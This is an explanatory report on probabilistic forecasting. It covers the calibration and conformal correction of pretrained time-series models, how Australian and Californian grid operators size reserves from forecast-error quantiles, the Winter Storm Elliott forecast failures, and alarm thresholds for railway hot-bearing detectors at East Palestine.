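The November 2026 study tested 14 pretrained models on 55 dataset configurations, which cover energy, traffic, weather, finance, health, sales and computing. None of the models received extra training on these datasets. The table gives average errors in percentage points for six of the models.

| Model | Pooled error | Horizon-wise error | Value-conditioned error |
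|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial-Base | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

The horizon-wise error was larger than the pooled error in 98% of the combinations of model and dataset, and by 40% on average. A high percentage is expected, because the horizon-wise error can never be smaller than the pooled error and chance variation alone usually makes it larger. The study therefore also tested whether the differences exceeded what chance would produce. Where there were at least 50 forecasts to compare, they did in 86% of cases for the forecast step and in 69% for the predicted value.

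Sundial's 80% intervals were far too narrow, containing only 40% of outcomes. Sundial offers the kind of output the operator needs to estimate the risk over five evening hours together, but its probabilities may still be wrong.

Adler and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion after testing five models (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong) on six datasets, including online reviews, shop sales, heart rates and crime reports. The average calibration error was close to or below 5 points on every dataset except patent filings, where all methods did badly. The pretrained models were better calibrated than ARIMA and an older neural network, whose intervals were consistently too wide. Unlike many models for images and text, the pretrained models were not generally overconfident. Adler and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train forecasting models on the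 pinball loss, which penalizes miscalibration directly.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Adler and colleagues measured the pooled error, which in the later study is also about 5 points for TiRex and Chronos-Bolt. The later study's results look worse mainly because it breaks the average down and includes Sundial and the older Chronos-T5 models. A 5-point error is large for this operator, because if the true risk of exceeding the 95% quantile is 10% rather than 5%, it is double the threshold at which standby power becomes worth buying. Both studies took their main results from quantiles between 10% and 90%, so the operator needs to test the 95% quantile separately.

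Adler and colleagues found overconfidence in long forecasts. Some models can forecast only a limited number of steps at a time. The simplest way to extend the forecast is to add the model's median forecast to the history, as if it were measured data, and run the model again. The second run doesn't account for the uncertainty of the first, so its intervals are too narrow. Simulating many random paths reduces the problem but takes more computing. TiRex and YingLong, which can produce a long forecast in a single run, tended to be better calibrated.

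### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

An operator can improve a model's calibration without retraining it. If past demand stayed below the model's 97.5% quantile only 95% of the time, the operator can use that quantile wherever a decision calls for the 95% quantile. Isotonic recalibration makes this correction for all probabilities at once. It fits a curve from each stated probability to the observed share of outcomes below that quantile, requiring only that the curve never falls.

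On daily traffic data from Seattle, Chronos-2's 90% intervals contained 77% of outcomes. Recalibration on the earliest forecasts widened the interval from the model's 5% and 95% quantiles to its 2.1% and 97.5% quantiles, and the wider interval contained 91% of later outcomes.

Across all models, recalibration on the earliest 20% of forecasts cut the pooled error on later forecasts by 37%, the horizon-wise error by 19% and the value-conditioned error by 15%. Errors at the worst forecast step fell much less than the averages. The pooled error fell most, by 51–62%, for Sundial, Chronos-T5 and TimesFM, which had started with the largest pooled errors. Drawing the calibration forecasts at random instead of from the past raised the cut in the pooled error from 37% to 67%, so here too a random split made a method look better than it would be in use.

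The gains are uneven because one curve moves every forecast in the same direction. In the operator's model, demand falls below the 95% quantile on 99% of mornings and 91% of evenings. Raising the quantile far enough to fix the evenings leaves the mornings at 99% or more, so the average error is still at least 2 points. Lowering it to fix the mornings makes the evenings worse. The study proves more generally that no single correction can bring the horizon-wise error below half of its original distance from the pooled error. For the Seattle traffic speeds with the 38-point errors, recalibration raised the horizon-wise error on later data from 10.5 to 11.7 points. Errors that depend on the predicted value persist for the same reason. Low and high forecasts of air pollution, for example, need corrections in opposite directions.

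A separate correction for each hour would address this, but it needs a lot of data. A year of daily forecasts gives the operator 365 evenings, and demand should exceed the 95% quantile on about 18 of them. Even if the evenings are independent of one another, the measured share of such evenings is uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way. If the operator splits the evenings into five groups by predicted demand, each group should contain fewer than four such cases, and the uncertainty grows to about 5 points. A correction based on so few cases may add as much error as it removes.

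### Intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It ignores the model's stated probabilities and builds intervals from its past errors, so it also works for a model that predicts a single number. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the history and set another part aside for calibration.
2. Forecast every value in the calibration part and record the size of each error.
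3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up, where α is the target miss rate.
4. Add this error to the new forecast, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

With 99 calibration errors and a target miss rate of 10%, the interval extends above and below the forecast by the 90th smallest absolute error, since 0.90 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that error is 38 MW and the forecast is 500 MW, the interval runs from 462 to 538 MW.

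The method assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the errors is equally likely. So if tomorrow's error is ranked with the 99 past errors, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the interval contains the outcome. This holds even if the errors are not bell-shaped or the model is bad, though a bad model produces wide intervals.

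The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Fang (2026) stresses in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* that coverage can be noticeably different with the set the operator actually has. With 99 independent errors, the true coverage is typically between about 87% and 93%.

An operator worried about shortages can apply the method to one side only, by recording demand minus forecast with its sign and taking the 95th smallest of the 99 values. The simplest way to protect five evening hours together is to divide the 5% risk equally, allowing each hour a 1% miss rate. With 99 errors per hour, the margin for each hour is then its largest recorded error. These margins are wider than necessary if shortages tend to hit several hours at once.

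Conformal prediction suits pretrained models. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a model which needs no local training leaves more local data for calibration. But the survey lists several newer conformal methods for time series that researchers have tested only with other kinds of forecaster.

The weak point is the assumption that forecast errors are exchangeable. Errors during a heat wave are large and come one after another, and last summer's errors may be a poor guide to this winter's. An extreme case comes from Australia's electricity market, which switched to settling trades every five minutes on 1 October 2021. In *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, Li (2026) set a 90% interval from forecast errors before the switch and kept it fixed. The interval contained only 51.5% of outcomes over the next 400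 days. This was the only large break among the nine announced changes that Li examined in power markets and at a central bank, so a drop this large is probably unusual.

### Adjusting the interval after every forecast

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, drops the assumption of exchangeability. It widens the interval after a miss and narrows it after a hit. The operator starts with the target miss rate as the working level and updates it after each outcome:

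new level = old level + γ × (target miss rate − 1 if missed, 0 if not)

The step size γ (gamma) sets how much each hit or miss changes the level. With a target of 0.10 and a γ of 0.02, a miss changes the level from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.02 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.082, and a hit changes it to 0.10 + 0.02 × (0.10 − 0) = 0.102. The operator then builds the next interval as before, with the new level in place of α. After the miss, the operator takes the 92nd of the 99 past errors instead of the 90th. After the hit, the position is still 90. Starting from 0.10, it takes five hits in a row to lower the position to 89.

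A miss lowers the level by 0.018 and a hit raises it by 0.002, so nine hits offset one miss. The level therefore stays steady only if about one forecast in ten misses. If six forecasts in a row miss, the level drops below zero and the method reports an infinitely wide interval, which can't miss.

These mechanics lead to a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes, however much conditions change. In the form that Fang uses, the share of misses after T forecasts is at most:

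target miss rate + (target miss rate + γ) / (γ × T)

For the operator, the second term is 0.12 / (0.02 × T), or 6/T, so the number of misses can never exceed 10% of forecasts by more than six. That means at most 16 misses in the first 100 forecasts and 106 in the first 1,000.

A larger γ tightens this limit but makes the intervals jumpier. With a γ of 0.1, the excess is at most two misses, but a single miss lowers the level from 0.10 to 0.01, so the operator has to use the largest of the 99 errors. With a γ of 0.005, the intervals change gradually, but the excess can reach 21 misses.

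### What the long-run guarantee leaves out

The guarantee concerns the share of misses over a long run of forecasts, which *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) explicitly distinguishes from coverage at each forecast. A useless method that gave an unlimited interval for nine forecasts in every ten and an empty one for the tenth would also miss exactly 10% of outcomes. An operator who uses one working level for all 24 hours could miss 4% of outcomes at night and 30% in the evening and still have the right average for the day. A separate level for each hour avoids this, but each level is then updated only once a day.

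Misses can also cluster in time. When a long calm spell pushes the working level close to 1, the intervals shrink to almost nothing. Fang's version of the guarantee for a limited period allows for this and, with the operator's settings, permits up to 60 misses in a 90-day stretch. That is a theoretical worst case, but if those 90 days are the winter peak, a good annual average is of little use to the operator.

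The method also reacts only after a miss, and sometimes well after it. Suppose the operator issues a forecast at noon each day for 6 p.m. the following day. If demand on Tuesday evening falls outside its interval, Wednesday evening's forecast has already gone out, so the first interval that can be adjusted for the miss is Thursday evening's. Longer delays are common in other fields, for example when a laboratory has to confirm a diagnosis. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) recommends checking the worst coverage over stretches of 100 or 250 forecasts as well as overall coverage.

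Better statistics can't remove this limit. Fang proves that if conditions may change without warning, no method can guarantee the coverage of every single interval unless it reports unlimited intervals. This is because the operator has to fix the interval before the outcome is known, and a sudden change can move the outcome outside any finite interval.

Fang therefore aims to control the average of the true miss probabilities, and shows in a simulation how serious the drawbacks of even that can be. The simulated series runs for 10,000 periods, with abrupt changes after periods 4,000 and 7,000, and the target miss rate is 5%. The first column of figures in the table shows the peak of the average true miss rate over the latest 500 periods, as a median across 500 runs. The other two columns describe the last 3,000 periods.

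| Method | Worst 500-period miss rate | Share of unlimited intervals | Median width of the other intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 27.9% | 0% | 13.2 |
| Adaptive conformal | 7.5% | 2% | 14.8 |
| Fang's method with a guarantee for every 500 periods | 0.1% | 96% | 18.7 |

Adaptive conformal inference did much better than its formal guarantee requires. It kept the worst miss rate near the target with intervals 12% wider than those of split conformal prediction. Some of that extra width was necessary because the narrower intervals missed too often. Before the first change, the two methods' intervals were almost equally wide. Fang's method met its guarantee for every 500-period window mostly by giving intervals too wide to be useful. Guaranteeing only the average miss rate since monitoring began required unlimited intervals just 3% of the time after each change, but that average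 responds slowly to recent problems.

### The cost in interval width

A wider interval misses less often, but it also leads the operator to hold more power in reserve. Adaptive conformal inference can widen intervals even when nothing has changed. Suppose each of 10,000 intervals has exactly a 10% chance of missing, independently of the others. The total number of misses will typically be within about 30 of 1,000 by chance. The operator's version of the adaptive method never allows more than 1,006, so after an unlucky run it has to widen the intervals even though they were already right.

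Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) work out when this matters in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. If the permitted deviation of the miss rate shrinks no faster than 1/√T, about the rate at which random variation averages out, a well-designed method can meet the limit and still learn the right interval as quickly as split conformal prediction in stable conditions. Any tighter limit forces extra errors, even if the forecaster knows the true probabilities. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed γ enforces a limit that shrinks like 1/T, so its coverage keeps fluctuating. Shrinking γ over time reduces the fluctuations but slows the response to a later change. Gui and colleagues propose using split conformal intervals and intervening only when the count of misses is about to exceed the limit. The intervention is crude, since it reports either an unlimited interval or an empty one. *The Price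 of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies the same trade-off and measures it by the increase in interval size.

*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) compared several methods on more than 3,000 series of real monthly sales, with forecasts up to 12 months ahead. Each method's score was the width of its interval plus a penalty for misses, so lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. Adaptive conformal inference and a simpler method, a version of split conformal prediction, both reached 90% coverage, but the simpler method had the better score. It kept a separate, regularly updated list of errors for each month ahead. All the forecasts came from ARIMA models, so the ranking may not hold for pretrained models or for series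 that change more abruptly.

When the date of a change is known in advance, the operator can discard the old forecast errors on that date and start a new list. Li tested this on a simulated series with a large, sudden shift. By the 50th forecast after the shift, coverage differed from 90% by an average of 3.5 points with the new list, 8.1 with adaptive conformal inference and 5.2 with the best of its variants. But if nothing changes on that date, restarting discards useful data. In simulations without a shift, coverage was off by 3.6 points with a restart and 1.7 with one of the adaptive variants. After 38 interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, restarting did worse than all five adaptive methods.

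For unannounced changes, the operator first needs a test for drift. Even knowing the date of a change may not be enough to make the intervals reliable. Li compared each method's interval at the 50th forecast after the Australian switch with the 351 days that followed, and even the best method missed 90% coverage by 45 percentage points. After a break that large, the forecasting model itself may need to change. In *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams*, Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler (2026) found that updating both the model and the interval balanced coverage and width substantially better under drift than adjusting the interval alone.

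## How do electricity grid operators act on uncertain forecasts?

Power lines cannot store electricity, so generators must produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. Grid operators cover forecast errors with reserve, which is generating capacity kept ready to produce more. The operators in Australia and California now calculate part of the reserve they need from quantiles of the forecast error. In ordinary conditions, this works about as well as simpler methods or slightly better. Extreme weather can cause errors far larger than those in the historical data, and control-room staff may then have to cut off customers.

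### Why forecasts determine the reserve

Large generators on a North American grid spin in sync and produce alternating current at 60 cycles per second (60 hertz). If customers draw more power than the generators receive from their fuel, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, relays automatically disconnect customers, and generators may shut down to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

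The operator has to forecast demand, wind output and solar output. Demand minus wind and solar is the net load, which the other power plants must supply. If demand is 15 MW above forecast and wind is 25 MW below, the other plants must supply an extra 40 MW.

Operators traditionally held enough reserve to cover the loss of the one or two largest generators or power lines. That rule doesn't account for the weather, and as wind and solar grow, the forecast error can exceed the output of any single plant.

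### Choosing a reserve level

Suppose the city's operator has scheduled 500 MW of supply for 6 p.m. on Tuesday, the middle of the demand forecast. The 90% interval is still 465 to 535 MW. Reserve costs 500 per megawatt for the hour, and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand costs 20,000. For comparison, AEMC's *2026 RSSR* (2026), a review of Australia's reliability settings, recommends keeping the cap on wholesale prices at A$22,800 in 2022 dollars.

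The operator can apply the cost-loss rule to each megawatt separately. Another megawatt of reserve is worth buying if the probability of needing it is above 500 / 20,000, or 2.5%. The operator should therefore buy reserve up to the 97.5% quantile of demand, which is 542 MW.

| Reserve | Chance of a shortage | Cost of reserve | Expected cost of shortages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 50% | 0 | 169,800 | 169,800 |
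| 35 MW | 5% | 17,500 | 8,900 | 26,400 |
| 42 MW | 2.4% | 21,000 | 3,900 | 24,900 |
| 60 MW | 0.2% | 30,000 | 300 | 30,300 |

The result depends on calibration. If the typical error is 30 MW, not the model's estimate of 21 MW, 42 MW of reserve leaves an 8% chance of a shortage. The expected total cost rises to about 43,000, which is 8,000 more than with the right reserve of 59 MW.

The quantile an operator plans for also implies a ratio between the cost of a shortage and the cost of reserve. The ratio is 40 for the 97.5% quantile, 20 for the 95% quantile and 2 for the median.

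### Australia's Forecast Uncertainty Measure

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the power system in the east and south of the country. AEMO's *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) define a region's excess supply as:

excess supply = conventional capacity + possible imports + wind and solar output − demand

Tasmania uses a slightly different formula. The error is forecast excess supply minus actual excess supply, so a positive error means the region had less to spare than AEMO expected. The Forecast Uncertainty Measure (FUM) is the 95% quantile of this error. If the FUM for tomorrow evening is 900 MW, there should be a 5% chance that excess supply falls more than 900 MW short of the forecast.

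A quantile regression calculates the FUM for each half-hour of the next 72 hours. Its inputs are:

- how far ahead the forecast looks
- forecast temperature and sunshine
- forecast wind and solar output
- the current error of the demand forecast, for horizons under 24 hours
- the current mix of coal, gas and hydroelectric generation
- the date and time

AEMO compares the forecast reserve with thresholds for three levels of "lack of reserve" (LOR). The threshold for LOR1, the mildest, is the larger of the FUM and the capacity the region would lose if its two largest credible failures happened in succession. The LOR2 threshold is the larger of the FUM and the capacity it would lose from the single largest one. AEMO forecasts LOR3 when it expects reserve to be zero or less.

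Suppose the largest failure would remove 700 MW and the two largest together 1,360 MW. With a FUM of 900 MW, the LOR1 threshold is 1,360 MW and the LOR2 threshold is 900 MW. If the FUM rises to 1,500 MW, both thresholds become 1,500 MW, and a forecast reserve of 1,450 MW triggers LOR2 without LOR1 coming first.

A declaration warns the market that the probability of involuntary disconnections is "more than remote", the legal test in AEMC's *Declaration of Lack of Reserve Conditions*. Generators can respond by offering more capacity, and AEMO can call on emergency contracts, but the declaration itself does not buy any reserve. WattClarity's *‘Actual LOR1’ in NSW from 15:43 on Thursday 18th December 2025* (2025) records that AEMO declared an actual LOR1 in New South Wales on that date. The requirement was 1,360 MW of reserve, and only 777 MW was available. The notice meant that losing the two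 largest sources of supply would have left some customers without power. AEMO uses the FUM to declare a forecast LOR1, but not an actual one.

AEMO limits how far the FUM can move, in case its systems malfunction. In New South Wales, the FUM cannot exceed 759 MW half an hour ahead or 2,652 MW two to three days ahead. For forecasts up to six hours ahead, it can rise by at most 19 MW from one run to the next, so a real jump in uncertainty would also take several runs to reach the thresholds. Beyond 72 hours, AEMO sets the FUM to zero and relies only on the size of possible failures, although forecasts that far ahead are usually less certain.

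The regression replaced an older statistical model in June 2024. AEMO's *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) gives the main reason as the risk of depending on an outside supplier's software, and describes the improvement in results as slight. AEMO retrains the regression every quarter, typically on five years of data, so the FUM can be out of date for up to three months if the errors change suddenly.

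Shell Energy and two industry associations asked AEMO to lower the confidence level from 95% to 50%. They argued that 95% causes too many false warnings, which can lead AEMO to activate expensive emergency contracts. But if forecasts are too high about as often as they are too low, the 50% quantile of forecast error is close to zero, and the FUM would almost never affect the thresholds. As in the worked example, 50% would make sense only if the precautions cost half as much as the shortage. The cost of false warnings is a more persuasive argument for improving the forecasts, which is the argument the Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission in response to the AEMO’s ST PASA Replacement Project* (2026) makes.

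AEMO kept 95% and deferred the question to a wider reform. According to AEMO's *Consultation on ST PASA Replacement Project* (2026), that consultation ended in July 2026, and AEMO aims to introduce the new guidelines on 31 March 2027 after running the new system in parallel with the old one.

### California's flexible ramping product

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs one electricity market every 15 minutes and another every 5 minutes. Through its flexible ramping product, it pays power plants and batteries to keep room to raise or lower their output, in case net load changes between one forecast and the next. The requirement's upper and lower limits should together contain 95% of the forecast errors.

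Until February 2023, CAISO used a histogram. For 6 p.m. on a weekday, it collected the errors at that hour on the previous 40 weekdays and took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. This gave nearly the same answer for a clear day and a cloudy one. The replacement, mosaic quantile regression, uses the current forecasts and the previous 180 days of data. For the upper limit, it works as follows:

1. For demand, wind and solar separately, fit a curve that predicts an extreme error from the forecast. The extremes are high demand, low wind and low sunshine, since all three leave the grid short.
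2. Combine the results into a single variable, called the mosaic.
3. Fit another quantile regression that predicts the 97.5th percentile of the net load error from the mosaic.
4. Cap the result if it is too extreme.

CAISO's *Quantile Regression Approach* gives the formula for step 2, where L, W and S are the extreme errors for demand (load), wind and solar, and NL is the one for net load:

mosaic = NL(histogram) − (L − W − S)(histogram) + (L − W − S)(regression)

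Suppose the histogram gives 1,500 MW for net load, while its figures for the three parts add up to 1,800 MW. The total is higher because the three extremes rarely occur together. If the regression figures for the parts add up to 2,000 MW on a cloudy day, the mosaic figure is 1,500 − 1,800 + 2,000 = 1,700 MW.

CAISO's market monitor compared the two methods in *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty* (Jeong, 2023). It gave both the same 180 days of history and tested them on February to September 2023. The table shows the upper limit in the 15-minute market for a group of western grids that trade in CAISO's real-time market.

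| | Regression | Histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, all hours | 96% | 97% |
| Average requirement, all hours | 1,367 MW | 1,510 MW |
| Average excess when the error passed the limit, all hours | 320 MW | 310 MW |
| Coverage, evening peak | 95% | 96% |
| Average requirement, evening peak | 1,765 MW | 1,801 MW |
| Average excess when the error passed the limit, evening peak | 424 MW | 375 MW |

The regression reduced the average requirement by 143 MW, or 9%, but had slightly more misses. In the evening, when demand peaks as solar output disappears, the reduction was only 2% and the misses were larger.

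Jeong compares the coverage figures with the 95% goal, which applies to both limits together, but the table appears to count each limit separately. Coverage at the lower limit was also 96%, so about 8% of errors may have fallen outside the regression's range instead of the intended 5%.

The regression gained so little because the forecasts are weak predictors of how large the extreme errors will be. Only 35% of the coefficients the monitor tested were statistically distinguishable from zero. There are also few extreme errors to fit. For each hour, 180 days give about 514 weekday observations and 205 weekend ones, so the most extreme 2.5% consist of about 13 and 5 observations respectively. Without the caps, the regression's results ranged from −870,000 to 400,000 MW. The evidence for adopting the regression was also weak, because CAISO had compared the candidate models on data that measured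 errors against the wrong time interval.

Jeong recommended returning to the histogram until CAISO had a better model. CAISO's own tests of day-ahead reserves also had mixed results. *Capturing Net Load Uncertainty RUC Uncertainty and Imbalance Reserve Requirements* (Motley, 2023) reported similar coverage and lower requirements over long periods, but a large difference in coverage on the most extreme days. CAISO still kept the regression. *Adapting Probabilistic Forecasts Based on Conditions* (Matsunobu, presentation, 2024 or later) lists the regression for both the ramping product and a day-ahead reserve.

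### What software does and what people decide

In both countries, software makes the forecasts and calculates the requirement. In California it also buys the ramping capacity, using a demand curve that weighs the probability of each net load against the cost, as in the worked example. Automated purchasing can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. CAISO's *Flexible Ramping Product Enhancements Demand Curve Implementation Error* (2023) describes a mistake that the February 2023 change introduced into this curve.

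| Time available | Typical action | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Adjust generators to hold the frequency; disconnect customers if it falls too far | Automatic controls |
| 5 to 15 minutes | Choose which plants run and buy ramping capacity | Market software |
| Half an hour to several days | Correct a forecast, declare a lack of reserve, call on emergency contracts | Staff, using software |
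| Minutes to hours in an emergency | Order planned disconnections | Staff |

Staff can overrule the calculations. AEMO may decline to declare a lack of reserve if the software's results are clearly wrong or the shortfall will soon pass, but it must then publish its reasons. California's operators can raise the demand figure that the market software uses, so that it schedules more capacity. *Recommendation to increase the FRP uncertainty horizon* (Westendorf, 2025) argues that they do this partly because the ramping product covers only minutes ahead, while they also face uncertainty about the next half-hour to two hours. A product covering that period could replace some manual adjustments.

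### Winter Storm Elliott

In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought sudden, severe cold to most of the eastern United States. In Chattanooga, Tennessee, the temperature fell from 49°F to 7°F (9°C to −14°C). FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, investigated the storm's effects on the grid. Their *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) examined the forecasts of eight grid operators in the worst-affected area.

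Many of these operators aim for an error of about 3% or less. Their forecasts of peak demand, made one to four days ahead, were off by an average of 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December. Of the 64 forecasts, 56 were too low. Power Magazine reported that even one day ahead, one operator's forecast for 23 December was 11.6% too low.

Errors of this size can exceed the reserve. Before the winter, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) expected 2,784 MW of reserve at a normal winter peak demand of about 30,300 MW. An 11% error on that demand is about 3,300 MW.

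The weather forecasts caused only part of the error. When some operators reran their demand models with the actual temperatures, the results were still wrong. Most of the models were trained on three years of data, which included only three Christmases, and the operators expected the holiday to reduce demand. In one area the cold was three standard deviations below the normal December lows. Many homes there have heat pumps, which need backup electric heaters in severe cold, so demand rises more and more steeply as the temperature drops. A quantile estimated from milder winters would probably also have been too low.

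Some staff corrected the forecasts by hand. Two utilities, LG&E/KU in Kentucky and Santee Cooper in South Carolina, added a margin for forecast error and had the smallest errors on 24 December. Both still had to disconnect customers during the storm, because power plants were also failing. At the worst point, 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly out of service. An operator that sets its reserve from demand errors alone would miss this risk. AEMO's measure includes errors in the supply forecast.

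Before dawn on 24 December, the frequency across the eastern grid dropped to 59.936 hertz. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, cut exports to its neighbours and asked customers to use less. It first estimated that the request had reduced demand by 7,400 MW, but the actual reduction was about 3,500 MW. TVA ordered local utilities to disconnect 5% of demand at 5:51 a.m. and another 5% at 6:12, and lifted the last order at 11:30. Two Duke Energy companies in the Carolinas disconnected about 1,000 MW each. Planned disconnections during the storm totalled more than 5,400 MW, the most ever recorded on the eastern grid.

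FERC and NERC concluded that operators should consider a wider range of outcomes several days before extreme cold. Operators usually plan for the next few days using a single expected value for demand, with allowances for the loss of one or two plants. This approach had not prepared them for high demand and widespread plant failures at a time when neighbouring grids had no spare power.

### Data centres

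The inquiry's possible reasons for the errors include new loads that do not follow the usual patterns. Some operators told the inquiry that they need to know where demand is growing and whether the growth comes from homes, factories or data centres. In August 2025, AEMO named data centres as one of the main causes of rising demand, according to Mining Weekly's *Investments keep Australia's grid reliability on track despite coal closures*. ERCOT's forecast for large flexible consumers addresses a closely related problem.

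One large data centre can be harder to forecast than thousands of homes with the same total demand. Unexpected changes in individual homes' demand largely cancel out, and the weather explains much of the remaining variation. A data centre's demand can depend on when its owner runs large computing jobs, which forecasters can't predict from the weather.

Suppose the city's 500 MW forecast includes a data centre that will draw either 40 or 80 MW, with equal probability, and that the forecast for everyone else has the same error as before. The 97.5% quantile rises from 542 to 555 MW, so the operator needs 55 MW of reserve instead of 42. If the owner announced the schedule a day ahead, the operator could adjust the forecast to match and would again need only 42 MW of reserve.

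## When should an anomaly detector raise an alarm?

An alarm is worth raising if a real fault is likely enough to justify the response and there is still time to respond. Wheel bearings about to fail are far rarer than the daily forecast errors that grid operators plan for, so most of a railway's bearing alarms can be false even with a very good detector, but stopping the train can still be right. A threshold can also be too high. At East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, an overheating bearing stayed below the railway's threshold for stopping the train until it was too late. Published accuracy scores are little help in choosing a threshold, partly because a popular scoring rule gives high scores to random guessing.

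### From a measurement to an alarm

An anomaly detector gives each measurement a score, with higher scores for more unusual measurements, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A trackside hot bearing detector uses an infrared sensor to measure each bearing as the train rolls past, and its score is the bearing's temperature minus that of the surrounding air. Without the subtraction, every bearing would score higher on a hot day. For a detector that relies on a forecast, the score can be the forecast error divided by its usual size.

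Engineers rarely have enough failure records to learn what a failing bearing looks like, so they often set the alarm threshold using data from healthy bearings. If they can accept one false alarm per 10,000 passes, they set it at the score that only one healthy pass in 10,000 exceeds. Even among 100,000 healthy passes, only about ten exceed that score, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be a third higher or lower than intended.

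A higher alarm threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more faults. Suppose healthy bearings average 30°F above the air temperature, with a standard deviation of 20°F, and failing bearings average 150°F above it, with a standard deviation of 40°F. Suppose also that both distributions are bell-shaped and that a million passes include ten failing bearings.

| Threshold above air temperature | Failing bearings missed, out of 10 | False alarms per million passes | Share of alarms that are real |
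|---|---|---|---|
| 90°F | 0.7 | 1,350 | 0.7% |
| 110°F | 1.6 | 32 | 21% |
| 130°F | 3.1 | 0.3 | 96% |

Raising the threshold from 90 to 130°F removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more than four times as many failing bearings. To reduce both kinds of error, the railway needs a measurement that separates healthy bearings from failing ones more clearly. In real data, false alarms probably fall more slowly as the threshold rises, because healthy bearings produce extreme readings more often than a bell curve predicts. For example, a stuck brake can heat a wheel whose bearing is fine.

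### Most alarms for a rare fault are false

Take a detector much better than the one in the table. It catches 99% of failing bearings and raises a false alarm on only 1 healthy pass in 10,000. If 1 pass in 100,000 involves a failing bearing, then 10 million passes include 100 failing bearings, of which the detector catches 99. The other 9,999,900 passes produce about 1,000 false alarms. The positive predictive value is therefore:

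99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

For rare faults, the positive predictive value depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 would raise the positive predictive value to about 50%, while catching the last failing bearing would barely change it.

An alarm that is right 9% of the time can still justify stopping a train. If a stop and inspection cost 5,000 and a derailment costs 20 million, under the cost-loss rule the train should stop whenever the chance of derailment is above 0.025%. Choosing how far to lower the threshold is harder. In the table, lowering it from 110 to 90°F adds about 1,320 false alarms, which cost 6.6 million, and catches 0.9 more failing bearings. If every such bearing would have derailed a train, the lower threshold prevents about 18 million in losses. If the next detector would have caught nine out of ten of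 them in time, the lower threshold prevents only 1.8 million in losses, which is less than the false alarms cost. Frequent false alarms may also make staff slower to respond to real ones.

### Using several readings

A fixed threshold uses only the current reading, so a bearing 100°F above the air temperature gets the same response whether it was 100°F above at the last five detectors or 40°F above at the last one. The first bearing may simply run warm, while the second is heating up quickly. A trend rule compares readings of the same bearing at successive detectors, so it can raise an alarm for the second bearing while its temperature is still fairly low.

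Subtracting one reading from another cancels anything that affects both equally, such as a bearing that always runs warm, but it doesn't cancel random error. If each reading is typically off by 10°F, their difference is typically off by about 14°F. If the two detectors are calibrated differently, all the bearings on the train should appear to warm up together, and the railway can subtract that shared change.

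Railways can wait for high readings from two detectors in a row before stopping a train. If false alarms at the two detectors were independent, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would fall to 1 in 100 million. In practice the gain is smaller, because a dragging brake can cause a high reading at both. The train also has to keep running until it reaches the second detector. That may be acceptable for a slowly wearing part, but a warm bearing can be destroyed over that distance.

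### The derailment at East Palestine

On the evening of 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine after a bearing on its 23rd car overheated and the axle broke. Thirty-eight cars left the track, several of them carrying hazardous chemicals, and a fire started. The train had passed three hot bearing detectors before it derailed, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, published in 2024.

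| Detector | Distance from the previous one | Bearing temperature above the air | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | – | 38°F (21°C) | No alarm |
| Salem | 11 miles | 103°F (57°C) | Low-priority alert to the monitoring desk |
| East Palestine | 19 miles | 253°F (141°C) | Critical alarm to the crew |

Norfolk Southern's rules required the crew to stop and inspect a bearing that was between 170 and 200°F above the air temperature. Above that range, the alarm was critical and the crew had to remove the car from the train. The crew also had to stop if one bearing was at least 115°F hotter than the bearing at the other end of the same axle. At Salem the bearing was 67°F below the 170°F threshold, so the detector did not alert the crew.

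The Salem reading triggered an alert at the railway's remote monitoring desk, but its low priority did not reflect the bearing's real condition, and the desk did not tell the crew to stop. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, investigated separately. Its *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1813* (2024) lists two possible contributing factors at the desk: the procedures for using detector readings and passing them on to crews, and the number of staff on duty.

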